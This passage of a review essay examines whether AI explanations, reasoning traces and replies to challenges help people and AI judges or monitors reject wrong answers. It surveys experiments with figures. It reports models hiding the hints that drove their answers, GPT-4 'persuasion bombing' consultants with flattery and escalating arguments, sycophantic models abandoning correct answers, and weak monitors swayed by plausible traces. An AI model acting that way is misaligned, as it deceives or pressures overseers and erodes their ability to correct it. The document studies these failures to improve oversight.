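This counts against the view that explanations always harm oversight, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The confidence interval is compatible with a fall in correct overrides from 40% to about 32%, or a rise to about 44%. The explanations also didn't clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. The acceptance rates imply a d' of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, and Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of explanations on right advice from their effect on wrong advice. The simplest reading is that people agreed somewhat more often with an AI that was usually right. They still agreed with it too rarely. Their accuracy was between 62% and 67% across conditions, whereas accepting all of its advice would have given them 75%.

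A second part of the same experiment found clearer harm from other supporting information. Some participants also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. When the two conclusions matched, showing them reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The match was no reason to trust the advice more, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions matched. When the conclusions conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. The result rests on few cars, but it is a clear example of people responding to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.

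*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasively explanations were written. Its 320 participants predicted either whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a school student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's predictions, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy did not fall, and the differences between the four conditions were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.44).

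People followed the AI more often when it explained itself, most clearly when the explanations were neutral. Extremely persuasive texts, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found them suspicious. Marusich and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis to see why more agreement had not improved accuracy, and found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

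Participants in the experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right. This may have limited the damage, because they could see how often the AI misled them. Participants in the student and used-car experiments received no such feedback, and overseers in real work often receive it late or never.

The basic pattern predates these language models. According to Mishra and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice generally improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Such averages can conceal opposite effects. The hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, which recorded people's first judgements, had a more favourable result. Explanations that showed which features had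 influenced the AI led people to adopt more correct advice, and people kept their own correct judgements as often as they did without explanations.

### Does expertise protect people?

The strongest claim that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice comes from the dermatology study, which also tested 153 primary care physicians. Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Zewe writes that clinicians "caught AI errors".

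The physicians' stable accuracy doesn't show that they rejected the AI's errors. Their task was much harder than the lay participants', since they had to identify a disease from a photograph, with hundreds of possibilities. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they were about as accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen by less than twelve percentage points, while the lay participants' could have fallen by perhaps seventy. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without any loss of accuracy.

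The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points). This fits the idea that experience protects people, but the measure may also count people who ignored the AI. Someone who is wrong whenever the AI is wrong must have agreed with it if the question is yes-or-no, but if there are hundreds of possible answers, they may have made a different mistake. Students are likely to do so more often than physicians.

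In the Columbia article, lead author Orson Xu offers a plausible account of the difference. An expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced reader may treat it as part of the evidence. A physician who reads that the two halves of a mole don't match knows how often that is true of harmless moles, so she can judge how much weight to give it. If this is right, her knowledge of the particular subject protects her. The physicians also had no obvious need for written explanations. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points when they saw only the verdict and by about 18 when they also read an explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their resistance had limits, since more of them deferred to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

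Other experiments give mixed answers on whether knowledge or experience helps. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had used AI before were harder to sway with text but also slower to accept correct advice, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. The evaluators of health proposals included 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community members. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, found that recommendations and written reasons affected the two groups in much the same way. Experience in screening proposals may not help much when there is no established fact to check the AI's reasons against.

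Research on clinicians is more positive overall. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. It classes the effect as positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. Only six studies measured safety, with two positive results and two negative. A positive effect on decisions benefits patients on average, but it doesn't show whether doctors will catch the AI's mistakes. The lay participants in the mole experiment also made better decisions overall.

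### When readers can check the reasons

The evaluators judged health proposals on objective criteria, which concerned facts they could look up in the proposal, and subjective criteria, which called for an opinion. Lane and colleagues found in the earlier version that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, written reasons made no difference to compliance. On subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. This would be expected if people rely on the wording of an explanation when they have nothing to compare it with.

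Records of mouse activity support the same conclusion. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection were more likely to override it, especially when they had the written explanation. The clicks may not have caused the overrides, since people who already disagreed with the AI had a reason to look for support. Still, the explanation seems to have been more useful to people who investigated it, because it identified which fact to check.

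Most explanations in these experiments gave people little to investigate. Nobody can check during an experiment whether a student will drop out, or confirm from a photograph alone whether a mole is cancerous. Mishra and colleagues note that their explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. They cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help mainly when readers can use them to verify an answer. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its predictions could become less likely to notice its large errors, because they focused more on the model than on the case.

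The results may therefore not apply to tasks where the reader can repeat each step, such as a calculation or a short logical argument. The explanation of a wrong sum, for example, will usually contain a visible mistake. Longer chains of reasoning, including the reasoning traces that some models display, are harder to classify, because a reader could check every step in principle but may not have the time or knowledge to do so.

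An explanation can create poorly founded doubts as well as poorly founded reassurance. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read biographies and decided, with advice from an AI, whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and others highlighted words related to gender, such as "she". People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw the gender words, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, even though the suspicion was reasonable on its face.

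In the experiments described so far, the model gave reasons for whatever answer it or another system had produced. Danry and colleagues (2025) instead tested deliberately deceptive explanations of claims that might be misinformation. These changed people's beliefs more often than honest explanations did. Marusich and colleagues, who cite the study, add that such explanations can also persuade people more than an answer with no explanation. If deceptive explanations accompany false answers and honest ones accompany true answers, then a persuasive explanation is more likely when the answer is false (a likelihood ratio above 1 in favor of error), and a reader who feels convinced should become slightly more doubtful. Nothing suggests that this holds for ordinary AI output, where errors are mostly unintended, but a reader who has only the text usually can't tell whether an explanation is deliberately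 deceptive.

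## Do reasoning traces help people and AI judges reject wrong answers?

In the most direct experiment with people, reading a reasoning trace did not change how many wrong answers they accepted, but it did lead them to accept more right ones. Reasoning traces affect AI judges more strongly and less predictably. The same traces can lead a weak judge to accept most wrong answers and a strong judge to reject many right ones.

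### Why a trace may not be a record

People have more reason to treat a trace as evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces the trace before the answer. A trace also reads like a person thinking. In one trace, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces users can read, recalls a standard trick for an integral, then writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and derives it again. Models also solve harder problems when they write traces, so the traces evidently serve some purpose.

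*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why a reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In a faithful trace, the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. But the model still has access to the question when it writes the answer, so it can answer directly from the question and bypass the reasoning. The trace may then fit the answer perfectly without having produced it.

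Researchers usually test whether a trace is complete by giving the model a reason for its answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023), and later Chen and colleagues (2025), added hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it. *CRoS* (2026) uses a strict version of the test. It takes questions that the model answers correctly on its own, adds a hint toward a wrong answer, and counts only the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

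A model that fails this test has left out one cause of its answer, but the text in its trace can still strongly affect that answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) chose items that three models included in over 99% of their normal answers, then inserted text into the traces that steered the models away from those items. The share of answers containing the items fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

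It is also hard to tell from a trace's text which steps mattered. Du and colleagues restarted small models from successive points in their traces, fifty times at each point, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps that read almost alike both suggested there might be a mistake. One changed nothing, while the other exposed a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but well short of what was possible using the restart results.

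Some of Du and colleagues' results are more encouraging for a reader looking for mistakes. When one small reasoning model ended with a wrong answer, it was already likely to give that answer at the first step in only 12% of cases. Usually it drifted or jumped there later, so the trace often contains the point where the model went wrong. A critic they trained to find the decisive steps did so fairly well in wrong solutions but much less well in right ones, and an overseer doesn't know in advance which kind she is reading.

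A faithful trace can also record bad reasoning. In an example from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a model has to say when Toyota first came to the United States. The trace mentions a car sold in 1958, notes that some sources might give 1957, and settles on 1958 as the commonly accepted answer, but the reference answer is 1957. The trace may well show exactly how the model went wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the date will probably find it careful and balanced.

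Faithfulness hardly matters to someone who can check every step, because a valid proof establishes its result however the model came to write it. It matters to someone who can't check the steps and relies on the trace as an account of what the model did, like the reviewer with the forty-second test run. Even if the trace accurately records why the agent thought the run was short, the agent may have been wrong about the cache.

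### People judging answers they can't check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how reasoning traces affect people who can follow an argument but can't easily solve the problem. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for every misjudgement.

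The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a short summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The summary is probably closest to ordinary use, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users something like a summary instead of the full trace.

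| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

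The paper doesn't report d', a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, so the values here are calculated from the acceptance rates. The paper's precision and recall figures imply acceptance rates that differ from these by less than two points.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly for traces. People who read the trace accepted right answers about 15 points more often and wrong answers no more often, and they had the highest d' of the five groups. One-sided explanations fit the description a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by almost fourteen.

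The last column is the paper's measure of "false trust". Seeing any kind of explanation led to less false trust than seeing only the answer. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell whether it was right. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups learned something from the explanations.

These results don't prove that traces help. Each acceptance rate is based on about a hundred judgements, and the rise in d' from 0.16 to 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. That interval is too narrow, because it treats each person's eight judgements as independent. The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against. None compares the trace with the answer alone, so the paper doesn't directly test the claim that traces mislead people.

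The tests give some support to two-sided arguments. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly than people who saw arguments for and against (p = 0.032). One-sided arguments raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 73% compared with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Overall acceptance was 57% both with two-sided arguments and with the answer alone, so the improvement didn't come from greater willingness to accept. But two-sided arguments were no better than the trace for overall accuracy. People accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with the trace, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.14).

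It's unclear why two-sided arguments would help. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one-half, without finding any in the solution. A model could write a paragraph like that about any answer. Perhaps seeing both sides reminds people that a wrong answer can have good arguments for it too, or perhaps the case against is more specific when the answer really is wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

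The participants also said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated it helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, as calculated from the published percentages. A rating of helpful therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.82, almost the same as the value assumed for the coding agent's caching story. That rating should have lowered a 50% chance of error to 45%.

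Participants accepted 98 of those 113 answers, including 43 of the 51 wrong ones. Accepting was a sensible bet, since only 45% of the answers were wrong and the bonus treated both kinds of mistake alike. But the same feeling of having understood would be nearly useless to an overseer who needs to be fairly sure. When participants did not find the trace helpful, they rejected 38 of the 49 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 38 right ones. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided against it.

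The experiment provides indirect evidence about whether people drop their doubts. Only people who said they knew the answer immediately gave their own before seeing the AI's. For everyone else, the experiment did not record any doubt that the trace could have ended.

### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

A reader who can't judge the answer may still notice that the reasoning is faulty. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. The researchers then asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

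People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound reasoning, so d' was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for omissions. Suppose an explanation has an even chance of being flawed, and a person reads it and sees no error. At these rates, the chance of a flaw falls to 27% if the flaw would be a contradiction, but only to 42% if it would be a missing step.

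Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. People may therefore do worse in practice than their average on the planted flaws suggests. However, readers may pass over a missing step because they think it is too obvious to need stating, and sometimes they are right.

People who missed a planted flaw agreed with the AI's verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. People who flagged the flaw averaged 3.30. Agreement may stop people from looking for errors, but it is just as possible that finding an error gives them a reason to disagree. Park and colleagues accept that their data don't show which comes first.

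Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers write that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but these rates appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound and any reported error was a false alarm. A confident tone may have made people report fewer errors of any kind. The effect was largest for omissions, which is some evidence that the confident tone also hid real flaws.

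The participants had an advantage over most users because they had just been asked to look for an error and the text was short. Real traces can be extremely long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averages over 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, on mathematical questions. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people also rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces as less interpretable and more demanding than summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm.

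Presenting a reasoning trace more clearly makes it easier to follow, but not necessarily easier to check for mistakes. Felder and colleagues turned traces into interactive diagrams, and 18 participants understood the model's strategy better and with less effort than from the raw text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants and planted errors in some of the reasoning. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and they trusted those formats highly and were less willing to check them.

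This is a problem for summaries, because they shorten a trace by leaving things out, and missing steps are the flaw readers notice least. In the exam experiment, the group that read summaries had a lower d' than the group that read full traces (0.39 against 0.57), but the difference is far too small to be conclusive.

### AI judges reading traces

Unlike a person, an AI judge can read 15,000 tokens without getting tired. Tu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, and it got only 23.2% right. Several AI judges then assessed each answer twice, once with the model's reasoning trace and once without. An answer counts as accepted if the judge said it was sure the answer was correct.

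The paper defines "overconfidence" as the number of accepted wrong answers divided by the number of all answers. This understates how often judges accept wrong answers, because the total includes correct answers too. With the trace, the Qwen3-8B judge's overconfidence was 65.8%, but only 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so the judge accepted 86% of the wrong answers. The next table converts the figures this way for three judges and adds a second set of answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Each cell gives the figure without the trace and then with it.

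| Answers from | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% | 1.39 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.50 → 0.68 |
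| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

With Qwen3-8B's traces, the weakest judge became much more lenient and the strongest, Claude, became much stricter. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because it rejected more answers and most of the answers were wrong. It also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Tu and colleagues interpret Claude's strictness as a strong judge making good use of the reasoning, but its d' fell from 1.88 to 1.59, a drop small enough to be chance. If Claude behaved the same way on other sets of answers, the traces would raise its accuracy only where more than about 62% of the answers were wrong.

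One likely reason is that a small model's trace on a factual question often shows it guessing. A judge that reads "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958" and has to say whether it is sure has good reason to say no, even when the guess is correct. The setup may exaggerate this reaction, since it gave judges no way to distinguish "probably right" from "probably wrong".

When most answers are right, a lenient judge can be accurate without being good at spotting wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B answered 94% correctly. Seeing the traces raised the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy from 75% to 95%, but the judge also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

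Each judge assessed the same answers with and without the trace, so the experiment is close to the two-step method used with people. Without the trace, the Qwen3-8B judge declined to accept about half of the wrong answers on Natural Questions, but it accepted 88% of those when it was given the trace. For Claude, the corresponding figure was about 1%. Of the wrong answers that the Qwen3-8B judge had accepted without the trace, it accepted 83% with it, so its two verdicts were almost unrelated. The judges had no memory of their first verdicts when they gave their second, so these changes are not quite dropped doubts. They do show that giving a weak judge the whole trace can lose correct verdicts that it would have reached from the answer alone.

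The judges were evidently sensitive to how smoothly the reasoning traces read. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as the fact that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. These statements can't make an answer about Toyota any less likely to be right, but putting them at the beginning of the trace lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18% and the Qwen3-8B judge's from 91% to 61%. Putting them at the end had much less effect. Making some of the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, but making more of them false did not consistently lower it more. Sensitivity to smoothness would be useful only if wrong answers usually came with clumsier reasoning.

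### Better writers and better judges

The lower half of the table suggests that reasoning traces often don't help judges reject wrong answers. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted most of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12% of them without the trace and 63% with it. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also fell, with d' dropping from 2.59 to 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the hardest judge to fool with a small model's traces, but its d' was now lower than the Qwen3-8B judge's, although it still accepted fewer wrong answers.

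Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong. They didn't test this directly, for example by having one model rewrite another's traces. The paper's tables also contain some mistakes, including a row for Claude on a different set of questions that repeats some of the figures for a Llama model. The rows used here are consistent with one another, and every judge that assessed DeepSeek's answers showed the effect.

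Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a small monitor flagged some answers when it saw them alone but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. A stronger monitor rarely did this. Together with Claude's reaction to the small model's traces, these results suggest that the outcome depends on how capable the judge is relative to the model that writes the trace. If so, better judges will help only while they remain more capable than the models writing the traces, which are also improving.

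In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether AI judges can detect errors planted in reasoning. They took mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step with a plausible but illogical one. Given the whole solution, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and in 40% to 55% of the untouched ones. A warning from such a judge is therefore weak evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 for o4-mini, the best of the three. The absence of a warning is stronger evidence that a solution is sound. When o4-mini found nothing wrong, the odds that the solution contained a planted error fell by about 90%.

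The same judges were poor at noticing missing steps. Even after Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges rated the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average.

Park and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their planted flaws and found the same weakness. Across the six models they tested, detection ranged from 70% to 94% for contradictions but only from 30% to 68% for omissions. Repeating the question did not reliably fix this. When a model checked each piece of reasoning five times, it found every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions on all five attempts.

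The judge caught many more omissions when its instructions were more specific. With a general instruction to look for errors, it caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. When the instruction listed the kinds of error to look for, it caught 79% and still wrongly flagged 20%, so d' rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. An instruction aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the judge then wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

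## What happens when an overseer questions the AI and it answers?

When an overseer questions a model's answer, the model may defend the answer or abandon it. The response depends heavily on which model it is and how the challenge is worded, but only moderately on whether the answer is wrong. When a model argues back, many people back down, including people whose initial judgement was confident and correct.

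### GPT-4 and the consultants

The best-known study of such exchanges is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick. Walsh describes it for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged the conversations and classified how GPT-4 replied when a consultant questioned its suggestions.

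When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 often kept it and argued harder for it. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about its effort. After more questions, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, restated logic and attempts at rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then said the consultant had supplied no financial data.

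Reports of the study's size differ because they count different things. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244 consultants. EDRM's *Report on the First Scientific Experiment* (2024) gives the same number for an earlier experiment at the firm, so 244 is probably the whole group from which the researchers drew their logs. Walsh writes that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells courses on auditing AI, counts 132 such attempts. Walsh also gives a total of 4,339 prompts. That is about 60 for each of the 72 consultants but only about 18 for each of the 244, so the total may cover the whole group.

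If these counts are right, the consultants who challenged GPT-4 averaged fewer than two attempts each. Unless one attempt could span several messages, few of them can have pushed long enough to see the replies escalate as described. The newsletter also says that GPT-4 escalated "without exception", but Walsh says only that it often did.

The reported results concern GPT-4's replies, not the consultants' decisions, and Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says the flood of data "could" overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement, which is a prediction. Randazzo goes further in Walsh's article and describes people who are persuaded or worn down until they accept the output. That may well happen, but a log of persuasive replies doesn't measure how often.

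Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, finds the study dated. It sorts replies by the ancient Greek categories of ethos, logos and pathos, and it tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results may not describe the models consultants use now. He adds that a model asked to validate its answer responds much as a person would. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, since a student might reasonably defend an analysis that a professor dislikes.

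The case appears to come from the earlier experiment, whose designers scored recommendations against one correct answer and chose a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. That partly answers Downes's last objection, but it leaves the study without a comparison. If GPT-4 was usually wrong, the logs show how it defended wrong recommendations but provide little evidence of how it defended correct ones. A model should defend a correct recommendation, and a consultant who questions it would want to see supporting data. A firm reply is a warning sign only if GPT-4 is firm more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

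### Models that abandon right answers

The opposite failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt its user's views. Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured it in *Challenging the Evaluator* with multiple-choice questions on subjects from common sense to medicine. They tested eight models on cases where the tested model disagreed with another model and was right about half the time. They then presented the other model's answer as a challenge, worded in several ways, and recorded whether the tested model adopted it.

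The table gives the averages for four kinds of challenge. In the last row, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose one, and no user objected. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published rates. As before, a ratio above 1 means error has become more likely.

| Challenge | Gave way when right | Gave way when wrong | Likelihood ratio of giving way | Likelihood ratio of standing firm |
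|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request to assess another answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Full reasoning for another answer | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 | 0.64 |

Models gave way more often when they were wrong, so their reactions were weak evidence of whether an answer was right. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being wrong, and the overseer asks "Are you sure?" and suggests another. The chance of error rises to 60% if the model gives way and falls to 38% if it stands firm. For the reviewer with the forty-second test run, the chance of error started at 57%. If her coding agent behaved like these models, a firm reply would lower it to 45%, still far above the 5% at which she would approve.

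Even these ratios are probably too favourable. When a model was wrong, Kim and Khashabi drew the challenge from a model that had answered correctly, so the challenger always proposed the right answer. The models may have changed their answers more often when they were wrong because the suggested answer was better, not because they could tell their own was bad. An overseer often suspects an error without knowing the right answer, or has a wrong alternative in mind. The reviewer, for example, knew only that the tests had finished too quickly and had no other explanation of the code to propose.

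Wording mattered more than correctness. Models adopted the suggested answer in 24% of cases after the formal request and in 84.5% after the bare assertion "The answer should be C", though neither gave a reason for the answer. A confident tone can therefore get most of these models to concede, whether or not they were right. Adding reasons to a formal challenge also raised the rate, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

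The models also differed greatly. When the challenge was "Are you sure?", GPT-4.1 abandoned 10% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones, so a concession from it had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 89% and 99%, so its concessions were almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. Llama's rare refusals to change its answer would have been better evidence, but only two or three of them involved wrong answers, too few for a reliable estimate. An overseer who knows how a model usually responds to challenges can interpret its reactions better, but those patterns can change with each new release.

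Seven of the eight models were less likely to switch answers when they compared the two answers side by side than when a user presented the same argument as an objection. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80% of its right answers when a user objected with full reasoning, but only 43% in the neutral comparison. Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest asking the model to evaluate a disagreement in a new session.

According to Kim and Khashabi, models that conceded seldom apologised. Instead, they distorted or discarded their earlier reasoning until it fitted the user's answer. An overseer who challenges a correct answer may therefore receive a fluent explanation of why it was supposedly wrong.

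### Confidence that rises under opposition

A model that remains confident after an overseer challenges it may not have good reason to be. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had ten models argue assigned sides of policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last ones, although the models had by then read most of their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance at the end.

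Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to about 100%. The clearest case is a debate between two copies of the same model. Prasad and Nguyen told some copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and their estimates averaged 50% at the start but 57% by the end. One copy could have had good reason to raise its estimate, but the other should then have lowered its own by about the same amount.

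The debaters were estimating their chance of winning from an assigned side, not their confidence that an answer was true. They may also have taken their own best arguments as a sign of success. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when a model reports more confidence after a challenge, because in these debates producing further arguments was enough to raise both sides' estimates.

A model can't resolve a reviewer's doubt just by standing firm, conceding or becoming more confident. These responses are informative only to the extent that the model behaves differently when it is wrong, and on present evidence the difference is small. If the model's reply names something the reviewer can check, such as an earlier test run, the reviewer can rely on that check rather than on how firmly the model spoke.

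### Conversations about true and false answers

Other experiments measured people instead of models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

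When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. They told right advice from wrong about equally well with either persuader, with a d' of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for a human. Claude won more agreement in both cases, and its lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude wrote with more conviction than the human persuaders did.

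These are comparisons between groups, and some people would have picked the wrong answer without any persuader. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded answers before giving any advice. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of them. The last was always the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

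Some students could talk with the assistant for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for half of the groups and always wrong for the rest. Some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students then abandoned their correct answer to the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Assistant's record | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
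|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Right four times | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

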